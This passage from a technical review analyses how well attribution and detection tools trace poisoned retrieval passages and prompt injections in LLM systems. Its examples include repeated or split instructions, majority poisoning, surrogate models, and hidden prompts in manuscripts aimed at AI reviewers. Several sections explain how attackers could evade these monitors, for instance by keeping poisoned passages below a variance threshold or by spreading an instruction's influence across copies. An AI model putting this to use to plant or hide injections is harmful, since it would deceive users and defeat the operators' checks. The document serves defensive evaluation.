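The tests of AttnTrace and PIShield suggest that the search should also attack the exact score the tool uses, and that researchers should report whether the same attacks both evade the tool and succeed against the model, because a planted instruction that the model ignores is no threat. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), the paper that introduced RAGOrigin, includes an attack on RAGOrigin's exact score, alongside two that only append other text to the poisoned passages.

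If a search fails to find a text that both influences the model and evades the tool, testers need to run it again with evasion as its only aim. PIShield lets through about 99.5% of clean texts, so texts that evade it are easy to find. A search that still can't find one is too weak to show anything about the tool.

A better test of AttnTrace would let the search reword the whole poisoned passage to lower the score AttnTrace itself gives it, until an honest passage ranked higher. About 250 questions would be enough to measure a success rate near 20% to within five percentage points. At five hours per question, that would take 52 days on one GPU, or less than a week on ten.

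## Answers driven by several passages at once

The searches against the Attention-Variance Filter and AttnTrace were each meant to hide a single poisoned passage. An adversary who can plant several has other options, because many tools score passages one at a time and can incorrectly score passages that work together. Suppose the adversary planted passages 3 and 7, and the model answers "1937". Either passage might have been enough by itself, or the model might have needed both.

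Both situations also arise without an adversary. Two encyclopedias may each give the year the bridge opened. Or one passage may say that the bridge opened in the same year as an election, while another gives the election's date.

### Two passages, three scores

Let the value of a context be 1 if the model answers "1937" and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
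|---|---|---|
| Value with neither passage | 0 | 0 |
| Value with one passage | 1 | 0 |
| Value with both passages | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Single-passage score of each | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value averages each passage's contribution over the two orders in which the passages can be added. If either passage alone is enough to produce the answer, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If both are needed, these contributions are reversed. Each passage comes first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is ½ in both cases.

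Shapley values therefore reveal both passages in both situations but don't show which situation it is, while the two simpler scores together do. Knowing the situation matters for repairing the answer, because removing one passage is enough only when the model needs both.

Removing both passages changes the answer, so a leave-one-out score of 0 for each, though accurate, doesn't mean that neither mattered. Testing pairs would catch this, but even fifty passages form 1,225 pairs.

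### Repeated claims and removal tests

Leave-one-out did badly in the published comparisons because several texts supported the same false answer. Wang and colleagues planted five false texts per question, and most of them could produce the false answer alone, so leave-one-out's precision was only 0.24 to 0.34 on the three question sets with false texts.

Shapley values handle repeated passages well only if the tool samples enough orders. When any one of five passages is enough to produce the answer, each order gives all the credit to whichever comes first. After five random orders, a given passage has a (4/5)⁵ chance, or 33%, of receiving no credit. The tool should then find about 67% of the planted passages, and its measured precision on MuSiQue was 0.68. With twenty orders, the chance of missing a passage falls to about 1%, and measured precision rose to 0.95.

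The HotpotQA results fit this arithmetic less well. Ten orders should be enough to find 89% of the planted texts, but precision was 0.75 and rose only to 0.78 with twenty orders. Some of the planted texts probably couldn't produce the answer on their own, since the single-passage tool also reached only 0.77.

ContextCite has the same problem. It keeps each passage with probability one half, so for any one of five interchangeable passages, the other four are all absent in only one run out of 16, and only those runs can be used to measure that passage's effect. TracLLM's search also does somewhat worse when there are more planted texts. Averaged over three question sets, it found 92% of them when there was one per question, 88% when there were three and 83% when there were five.

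CausalArmor relies on leave-one-out scores, so it has the same weakness. In the earlier bank transfer example, the user's request had an influence of 0.05 per token and the malicious email had an influence of 1. If a second email carried the same instruction, removing the first might lower the log-probability of the 20-token action only from −4 to −4.2. The first email's influence would then be 0.01 per token, and so would the second's if the two were interchangeable. Neither email would have more influence than the request, so CausalArmor would allow the transfer.

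Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal adversary could spread influence so thinly that no single span of text crosses the threshold, and they leave tests of groups of spans to future work. They think such attacks would be hard to write, because instructions in ordinary language tend to concentrate their influence in one place. They also report that CausalArmor held up well when attackers split instructions across several turns.

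That evidence is reassuring about split instructions but has little bearing on repeated ones. If an action depends on every piece of a split instruction, removing any piece prevents the action, so leave-one-out gives each piece a high score. When an instruction appears twice, neither copy is necessary, so leave-one-out can give both a low score. AttriGuard avoids this problem by weakening all the outside text at once.

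### Repeated claims and attention

Repetition also makes attention harder to interpret. Because attention weights add up to 1, *m* tokens that match a query equally well can each receive at most 1/*m* of the weight. Five such tokens in five poisoned passages could get at most 0.20 each, whereas a single token might get nearly all the weight. Wang and colleagues call this effect attention dispersion and built AttnTrace partly to deal with it.

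They prove an upper limit on the weight any one token can receive when the tokens don't all match the query equally well. The limit falls as more tokens can produce the answer and as their key vectors become more alike. For identical vectors, it is exactly 1/*m*.

The proof is less general than it sounds. If *s* measures how much the key vectors differ, scaled by the length of the query vector, the limit is

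largest weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (*m* − 1) e^(−*s*√*m*))

When *s* is 1, this gives 0.80 for two tokens, 0.70 for five and 0.96 for fifty. The limit therefore falls and then rises as the number of tokens grows, and it guarantees dispersion only when the tokens are nearly identical. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence. As they replaced more of the clean HotpotQA texts with poisoned ones, keeping the total length constant, the largest weight on any poisoned token fell steadily.

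AttnTrace counters the dispersion of attention across several passages by scoring passages within random 40% subsets of the context. With five poisoned passages among fifty, a poisoned passage in a subset appears with an average of 1.6 other poisoned passages instead of four, and 13% of the time it appears with none. If the poisoned passages present always divided a fixed amount of attention equally, each one's average share would rise from 20% in the full context to about 47% in the subsets.

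Reduced competition can't be the whole reason sampling improves a ranking. Within one head, if the query and key vectors stay the same, extra poisoned tokens shrink the weights on all other tokens, honest or poisoned, by the same factor. Sampling may also help because a model might rely mainly on one of several interchangeable passages. Subsets without that passage would force the model to use the others, which would raise their scores.

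The Attention-Variance Filter has no such correction. Suppose an adversary writes five of the ten passages, and each of these gets 14% of the attention while each honest passage gets 6%. Every share is 4 points from the average of 10, so the variance is 4², or 16. This is below the filter's threshold of 26.2, so the filter keeps all ten passages, although the five poisoned ones together get 70% of the attention.

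The next table shows how much attention poisoned passages can draw before the filter reacts, assuming ten passages with equal shares within each group.

| Poisoned passages | Largest share for each | Largest combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 18% | 53% |
| 5 | 15% | 76% |

Choudhary and colleagues say that detection works best when the adversary controls only a small part of the set. But even two poisoned passages can together receive much more attention than a single one can.

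### Passages that work only together

Tools that test each passage alone have the opposite weakness, because they can miss passages that change the answer only in combination. In the TracLLM paper, Wang and colleagues planted pairs of texts, one containing the false answer and the other directing the model to it. These pairs changed GPT-4o-mini's answer 65% of the time in long documents and 75% in retrieved passages. Dahal and Xiong had rarely managed to build an attack that needed an honest passage as well as a poisoned one, so this kind of attack appears to be much easier when the attacker writes both passages.

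The single-passage tool found only 14% of the planted texts in the long documents and 36% in the retrieved passages. TracLLM found 95% and 91%, because its Shapley step credits a text that affects the answer only when another text is also present. AttnTrace later found 98% and 99% in the same two settings and was more than fifteen times faster than TracLLM.

Wang and colleagues then tested AttnTrace on instructions divided into four pieces and scattered through long documents. They used 100 such instructions, again with GPT-4o-mini as the target. Because current models mostly resisted these attacks, they removed the user's own instruction from the prompt, which made the attacks easier. These are the results on MuSiQue, next to those for whole instructions inserted five times:

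| Tool | Precision, whole instructions | Recall, whole instructions | Precision, split instructions | Recall, split instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| RAGOrigin | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| RAGForensics | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

AttnTrace lost little accuracy. It named five passages when there were usually four to find, so its precision couldn't go far above 0.80. When it named ten passages, its recall rose to 0.98 and its precision fell to 0.44. The pattern was similar for stories and meeting transcripts. AttnTrace's precision was 0.84 for stories and 0.81 for transcripts, while RAGOrigin's was 0.32 and 0.33.

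RAGOrigin did badly because it scores each passage independently. According to *Who Taught the Lie?*, it combines three measurements:

1. How closely the passage matches the question in the retriever's vectors.
2. How well a small language model can predict the question from the passage.
3. How probable the wrong answer is when the passage is the only context.

RAGOrigin puts the three measurements on a common scale and averages them. It then sorts the passages into two clusters and flags the cluster with the higher average. The third measurement scores each passage on its own, so a passage containing only a quarter of an instruction will usually score low on it.

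The test was also a poor match for RAGOrigin's purpose. The researchers inserted the pieces directly into documents, so the pieces didn't have to resemble the question. In a real retrieval system, the retriever would have to select every piece, so an adversary would probably need to make each one resemble the question. That would raise the first two measurements and make the attack harder to write. RAGOrigin might therefore do better on split instructions in retrieved passages than it did in this test.

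RAGForensics uses a language model to identify poisoned texts in batches of retrieved texts. *Who Taught the Lie?* reports that RAGForensics relies on an obvious connection between a poisoned text and the answer, and fails when the adversary disguises that connection. One way to disguise the connection is to split an instruction across several passages.

AttnTrace's success is harder to explain. A MuSiQue document has about 112 passages, so all four pieces land in the same 40% subset only about 2% of the time. In nearly all the subsets, the model couldn't have carried out the instruction. But AttnTrace gives the model the finished answer instead of having it write one, so the answer's tokens can still attend to similar words in one piece when the others are missing. AttnTrace, like the Attention-Variance Filter, may therefore succeed partly by matching words. If so, it would do worse on pieces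 that share no words with the answer.

### What TracLLM guarantees

TracLLM is the only one of these tools with a proof that covers both repeated and interdependent passages. The proof deals with two idealised cases, which Wang and colleagues name after ideas from game theory. In a unanimity game, the model gives the answer exactly when every responsible passage is present. In an existence game, it gives the answer exactly when at least one of them is present.

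TracLLM is certain to report all the responsible passages if one of these rules holds for every possible selection of passages, it uses exact Shapley values, and it reports at least as many passages as are responsible. The Shapley values must be computed by giving a selection a value of 1 when the model gives the answer and 0 when it doesn't. The search then keeps every group that contains a responsible passage, because there are at most as many of these groups as responsible passages, and every other group scores zero.

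The guarantee doesn't identify which of the reported passages were responsible. If TracLLM reports five passages and only one was responsible, the other four are false positives. If an adversary plants more passages than TracLLM reports, the operator can remove the reported ones, check whether the answer changes, and run the tool again if it doesn't. With ten planted instructions per document, this process took 2.11 runs on average and lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

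Some realistic cases follow neither rule. Suppose the model answers "1937" whenever at least two of three poisoned passages are present. Removing one leaves two, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0. One passage alone does not produce the answer, so each also has a single-passage score of 0. Each has a Shapley value of ⅓, which would expose all three if the tool scored every passage separately.

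But TracLLM begins by scoring groups of passages. If two of the three passages fall into one group and the third into another, the first group produces the answer by itself and the third passage's group scores zero. With fifty passages in eight groups, this happens about 29% of the time in the first round. The third passage's group then ties with six others for the four remaining places. If TracLLM breaks the tie at random, it discards that group three times in seven.

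It would still find the other two, and removing them would correct the answer. But the third passage would stay in the collection, and the adversary would need to add only one more to restore the attack.

The guarantee also doesn't cover answers the model would give without any passages, because both games require the answer to disappear when the responsible passages are removed. It doesn't cover a model that follows the majority of its passages either, because the number of poisoned passages needed would then depend on the number of honest ones.

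### When most of the passages are poisoned

Suppose six of the ten passages give 1937 as the year the bridge opened and four give 1932. Either the six or the four could be lies. The text is the same in both cases, and so is every attention weight, gradient and removal score. A tool that uses only the passages and the model must therefore flag the same passages in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

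The same argument would apply if only one passage said 1937, except that a defender can then assume that honest passages outnumber poisoned ones, as Choudhary and colleagues do. Certified Robust RAG, for example, fails once an adversary poisons more than half of the retrieved passages.

A tool can still find what caused the answer when most of the passages are poisoned. Removing the six poisoned passages would still change the answer from "1937" to "1932". But the operator could no longer treat disagreement with the other passages as a sign of dishonesty.

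RAGOrigin gets around the problem with two kinds of outside evidence, a user's report that the answer is wrong and the rest of the collection. The default test in *Who Taught the Lie?* plants five poisoned texts in a system that retrieves only five, so every passage the model sees may be poisoned. RAGOrigin therefore works down the retriever's ranking in batches of five and has the model answer from each batch separately. It stops when half of the batches have failed to reproduce the wrong answer.

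If the first batch is entirely poisoned and the second is clean, RAGOrigin stops after ten passages and compares the five poisoned ones with the five clean ones. If an adversary plants twenty passages that fill the first four batches, RAGOrigin continues through four clean batches. The number of clean passages in the comparison therefore grows with the size of the attack.

This works only if genuine passages appear further down the ranking and the model wouldn't give the false answer from memory. If it would answer "1937" anyway, every batch might reproduce that answer and RAGOrigin would keep going. *Who Taught the Lie?* also assumes that users report errors honestly. If someone reported the correct answer, "1932", as an error, RAGOrigin would search for the passages that produced it and might flag genuine ones.

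## What a flag is worth in live screening and in investigation

RAGOrigin starts from a user's report that an answer is wrong. A tool that screens every answer has no such report, and nearly all the answers it checks will be harmless. A flag is therefore much weaker evidence in screening than in an investigation, even if the tool is equally accurate in both.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers, and poisoned passages produced 1 in 1,000 of them, or 100. A screening tool catches 90% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 57 is real. In general, if π is the share of answers that are poisoned,

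precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

The table applies this formula to tools that all catch 90% of poisoned answers.

| Share of answers poisoned | Precision at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Published tests tend to look like the top row. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector they tested themselves had a good AUC of 0.879, but if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alarms would have been real. Changing only the share of hard-to-classify harmless sessions moved that figure between 3.9% and 11.7%.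 Better detectors have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports one whose precision falls from 0.893 when one text in ten contains an injection to 0.070 when one in a thousand does.

An operator can improve these odds by checking fewer answers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks may make up a larger share. Similarly, CausalArmor checks only an agent's privileged actions.

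Another option is to run a second tool on everything the first one flags. If the second tool had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 true alarms and about 250 false ones, raising precision to about a quarter. But the mistakes probably won't be independent, because an honest passage that holds the only answer can trigger an attention tool, and a removal test would then confirm that the passage was influential.

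### What a false alarm costs

If a person spent two minutes on each of the 5,085 alarms in the first example, the review would take about 170 hours.

Automatic removal avoids that work but can damage correct answers. The Attention-Variance Filter lowered accuracy on clean questions by 4 to 6 percentage points on average. If ordinary traffic resembled those questions, the system would lose roughly 5,000 correct answers per 100,000 questions, and the filter would prevent at most 100 poisoned ones. A poisoned answer may do more harm than an ordinary mistake, but it would have to do about fifty times as much to justify the filter at that rate of poisoning. A more lenient threshold helps only a little. When Choudhary and colleagues raised it from 26.2 to 40, the share of clean sets that lost a passage fell from 24% to 17%.

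False alarms also accumulate when an agent reads several pieces of outside text during one task. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on harmless tool outputs. One, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of the AgentDojo outputs, which would have interrupted 69% of the tasks. Another, PIGuard, classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

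The best detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs. With its threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it caught 82% of the AgentDojo injections and all of the injections in a second agent benchmark. So a detector can find planted instructions with few false alarms, at least when attackers don't adapt. But 339 outputs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, most alarms would be false if attacks were as rare as 1 in 1,000.

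Live screening also has to be fast, because the system must hold each answer back while the tool scores it. According to Wang and colleagues, a live agent typically needs a result in a few seconds or less, but AttnTrace takes about 10 to 20 seconds. Each of its thirty subsets takes about a second, so running them in parallel could shorten the wait, but it wouldn't reduce the total computation. At the speeds measured on Natural Questions, the tools would need this much time on a single GPU:

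| Tool | 100,000 answers | 100 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 10 days | 14 minutes |
| TracLLM | 167 days | 4 hours |

### Starting from a bad answer

In an investigation, the tool only has to rank the suspect passages, and a false positive means someone reads one more passage.

Most bad answers may still have nothing to do with an attack. If the model gets 5% of unpoisoned questions wrong, the 100,000 answers include 4,995 ordinary mistakes and 100 poisoned answers. A tool that always names five passages will also name five for each ordinary mistake. But an investigator can often see quickly whether a named passage states the false answer or contains an instruction. If the passage contains an honest mistake, it is still worth correcting.

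The tool flags a fixed number of passages, which limits its precision. If it flags five passages when only three are poisoned, its precision can't exceed 3/5, or 0.6. AttnTrace's precision of 0.59 on Natural Questions, with three planted texts per question, is therefore close to the maximum, and its recall of 0.99 means it found almost all of them. With three instructions planted in each MuSiQue document, its precision was 0.69, which is above 0.6 because some instructions were again split across two passages. The recall of 0.93 implies about 3.7 poisoned passages per document, so the highest possible precision was about 0.74.

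Readers can also use this limit to find errors in published figures. The AttnTrace paper gives a precision of 0.65 for Qwen-2.5-7B on Natural Questions, which is impossible because three planted texts and five flags allow at most 0.6. Most of the other figures in that row match the model's MuSiQue results, so they may have been put there by mistake.

For someone repairing an answer, it matters more whether removing the named passages stops the attack. Wang and colleagues planted three texts per question, removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest and ran the model again:

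| Where the texts were planted | Kinds of attack | Attack success before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documents (MuSiQue) | 6 | 57–86% | 1–3% |
| Retrieved passages (Natural Questions) | 4 | 32–56% | 0–6% |
| Memory of a healthcare agent | 5 | 76–93% | 2–7% |

In tests on other models, the weakest repair was on Llama-3.1-70B with Natural Questions, where attack success fell from 51% to 11%, compared with 3% without an attack. These figures don't show how often the correct answer came back, because a model that stops giving the adversary's answer may give a different wrong one.

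Tran and colleagues describe tools of this kind as "still largely diagnostic rather than preventive". The user who reported the problem has already received the bad answer. But deleting the passage from the collection protects later users, so an investigation is more useful when many people ask similar questions.

### Detectors in unfamiliar settings

An automatic detector could also start an investigation, provided it works on the text the system reads. Liu found that a detector's success on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its success on another. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 full BIPIA inputs.

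Attention Tracker has a similar weakness. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested it on five open models. Its average AUC was 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, where guessing would give about 0.5. The AgentDojo AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.83 across the models. Using AgentDojo examples to choose the attention heads raised the average only to 0.62.

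Attention Tracker assumes that an attack draws attention away from the instruction, so it uses only heads that behave this way. Kawasaki and Lee found that on AgentDojo, 42% of the heads in one model gave the instruction a larger share of their attention during an attack. Their alternative uses heads whose attention to the instruction either rises or falls. It scored 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on other data, which suggests that operators need training examples from their own systems. The AgentDojo evidence is limited, however, to 51 samples from two of the benchmark's four areas.

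The length of the text matters too, and attribution can help by shortening what a detector has to check. Wang and colleagues used AttnTrace to pick the three most influential passages from each MuSiQue document, then ran Attention Tracker on those passages alone. On clean documents, false positives fell from 13% to 6%. For a basic planted instruction, missed attacks fell from 64% to 21%. Another detector, DataSentinel, went from flagging every clean document to flagging 6%, although it now missed up to 21% of attacks.

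AttnTrace returns three passages even for a clean document, so the detector has to check whether they contain an instruction. The combination wouldn't help with a passage that only states a false date, because there is no instruction to detect. A 6% false positive rate is also still too high for screening when attacks are rare.

### Using one model to trace another

GPT-5's internals are closed, so Wang and colleagues traced its answers with Llama-3.1-8B as a surrogate. On Natural Questions, this method found 97% of the planted texts behind GPT-5's answers. On MuSiQue, it found 92% of the poisoned passages, and removing the top five reduced attack success from 60% to zero.

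These scores describe Llama's processing, which is likely to match GPT-5's when a planted text plainly states the answer. But GPT-5 might use a passage that the smaller model can't process correctly, and the tool could then rank the wrong passage first. The evidence about GPT-5 comes from the last step of the test, where the researchers removed the named passages and ran GPT-5 again.

An adversary can also study the surrogate, since anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B and see how a tool built on it would score a passage.

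This weakens the argument that a successful attack must leave a trace. When one model both answers and supplies the scores, a passage has to change that model's answer without receiving much of its attention. But if GPT-5 answers and Llama supplies the scores, a large influence on GPT-5 need not leave any trace in Llama. Similar models may still respond to similar words, so it is unclear how much easier evasion would be. The adaptive tests of AttnTrace and the Attention-Variance Filter don't show this, because each used the same open model for both tasks.

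An operator could keep the choice of surrogate secret, but an attacker would have only a few popular open models to guess from. A better safeguard is to remove the suspect passages and run the original model again, which requires only ordinary access to it. If the bad answer remains, the passages the surrogate flagged don't fully explain it.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with instructions hidden in white or extremely small text, like those Nikkei had reported. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the reviewer to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three gave detailed directions about which strengths to praise and which minor weaknesses to mention. Many used nearly identical wording, which suggests that the authors copied from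 one another.

Lin treats 18 as a lower bound, because authors could include an instruction in the version they submit for review and delete it before posting the paper. Lin rejects the defence that the practice catches reviewers who break the rules by using AI, because a genuine trap would reveal AI use without benefiting the author. Some AI reviews are also official. Starting with its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gives every submission an AI-generated review, without a score, alongside the human ones.

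Wang and colleagues tried AttnTrace on one paper with a hidden instruction. GPT-4o-mini's review of the paper strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace, using Llama-3.1-8B as the surrogate, divided the 18,350-word paper into 100-word passages and ranked the one with the instruction first. This took 36 seconds.

The case shows that AttnTrace can locate such an instruction in a full-length paper, but not that the instruction caused the favourable review. Wang and colleagues don't report what GPT-4o-mini wrote without the instruction, and it might have recommended acceptance anyway.

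Peer review is a good setting for attribution because nobody needs the result within seconds. At 36 seconds each, one GPU could process 20,000 submissions in a little over eight days. The tool would return a top passage for every paper, but a person could usually recognise an instruction to the reviewer at a glance. For hidden text, Lin recommends a simpler check, in which software compares the text stored in the file with the text visible on the page. This works whether or not the instruction influenced the review.

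Neither method would do much about a paper that sways the reviewer through its ordinary wording. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the ARC-JSD team) rewrote abstracts without changing the science. When the original AI review had recommended rejection, the rewriting succeeded more than half the time. In another experiment, described in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), rewriting papers raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points.

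An attribution tool might correctly give a rewritten abstract a high score, but an honest abstract should influence a review too. Removing the abstract would measure the effect of having any abstract. To measure the manipulation's effect, an investigator would have to compare the rewritten abstract with the original, which only the authors have.

### Truth and the model's memory

The same limit applies to a passage that states a fact. Suppose nine passages repeat an old error about the bridge's opening date and passage 7 corrects it. If the model follows passage 7, a tool may rank it first, just as it would if passage 7 were the lie. Only an outside source, such as a newspaper from the day the bridge opened, can settle which date is right.

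A ranking also doesn't show whether the answer came from the passages. AttnTrace returns five passages even when the model has answered entirely from memory. Wang and colleagues note that an answer depends on the model as well as its context, and they leave tracing answers back to training data for future work.

An investigator can check for this by removing all the passages and asking the question again. If the model still answers "1937", deleting passage 7 won't correct the answer. Even then, the model may have both remembered the date and read it in passage 7.
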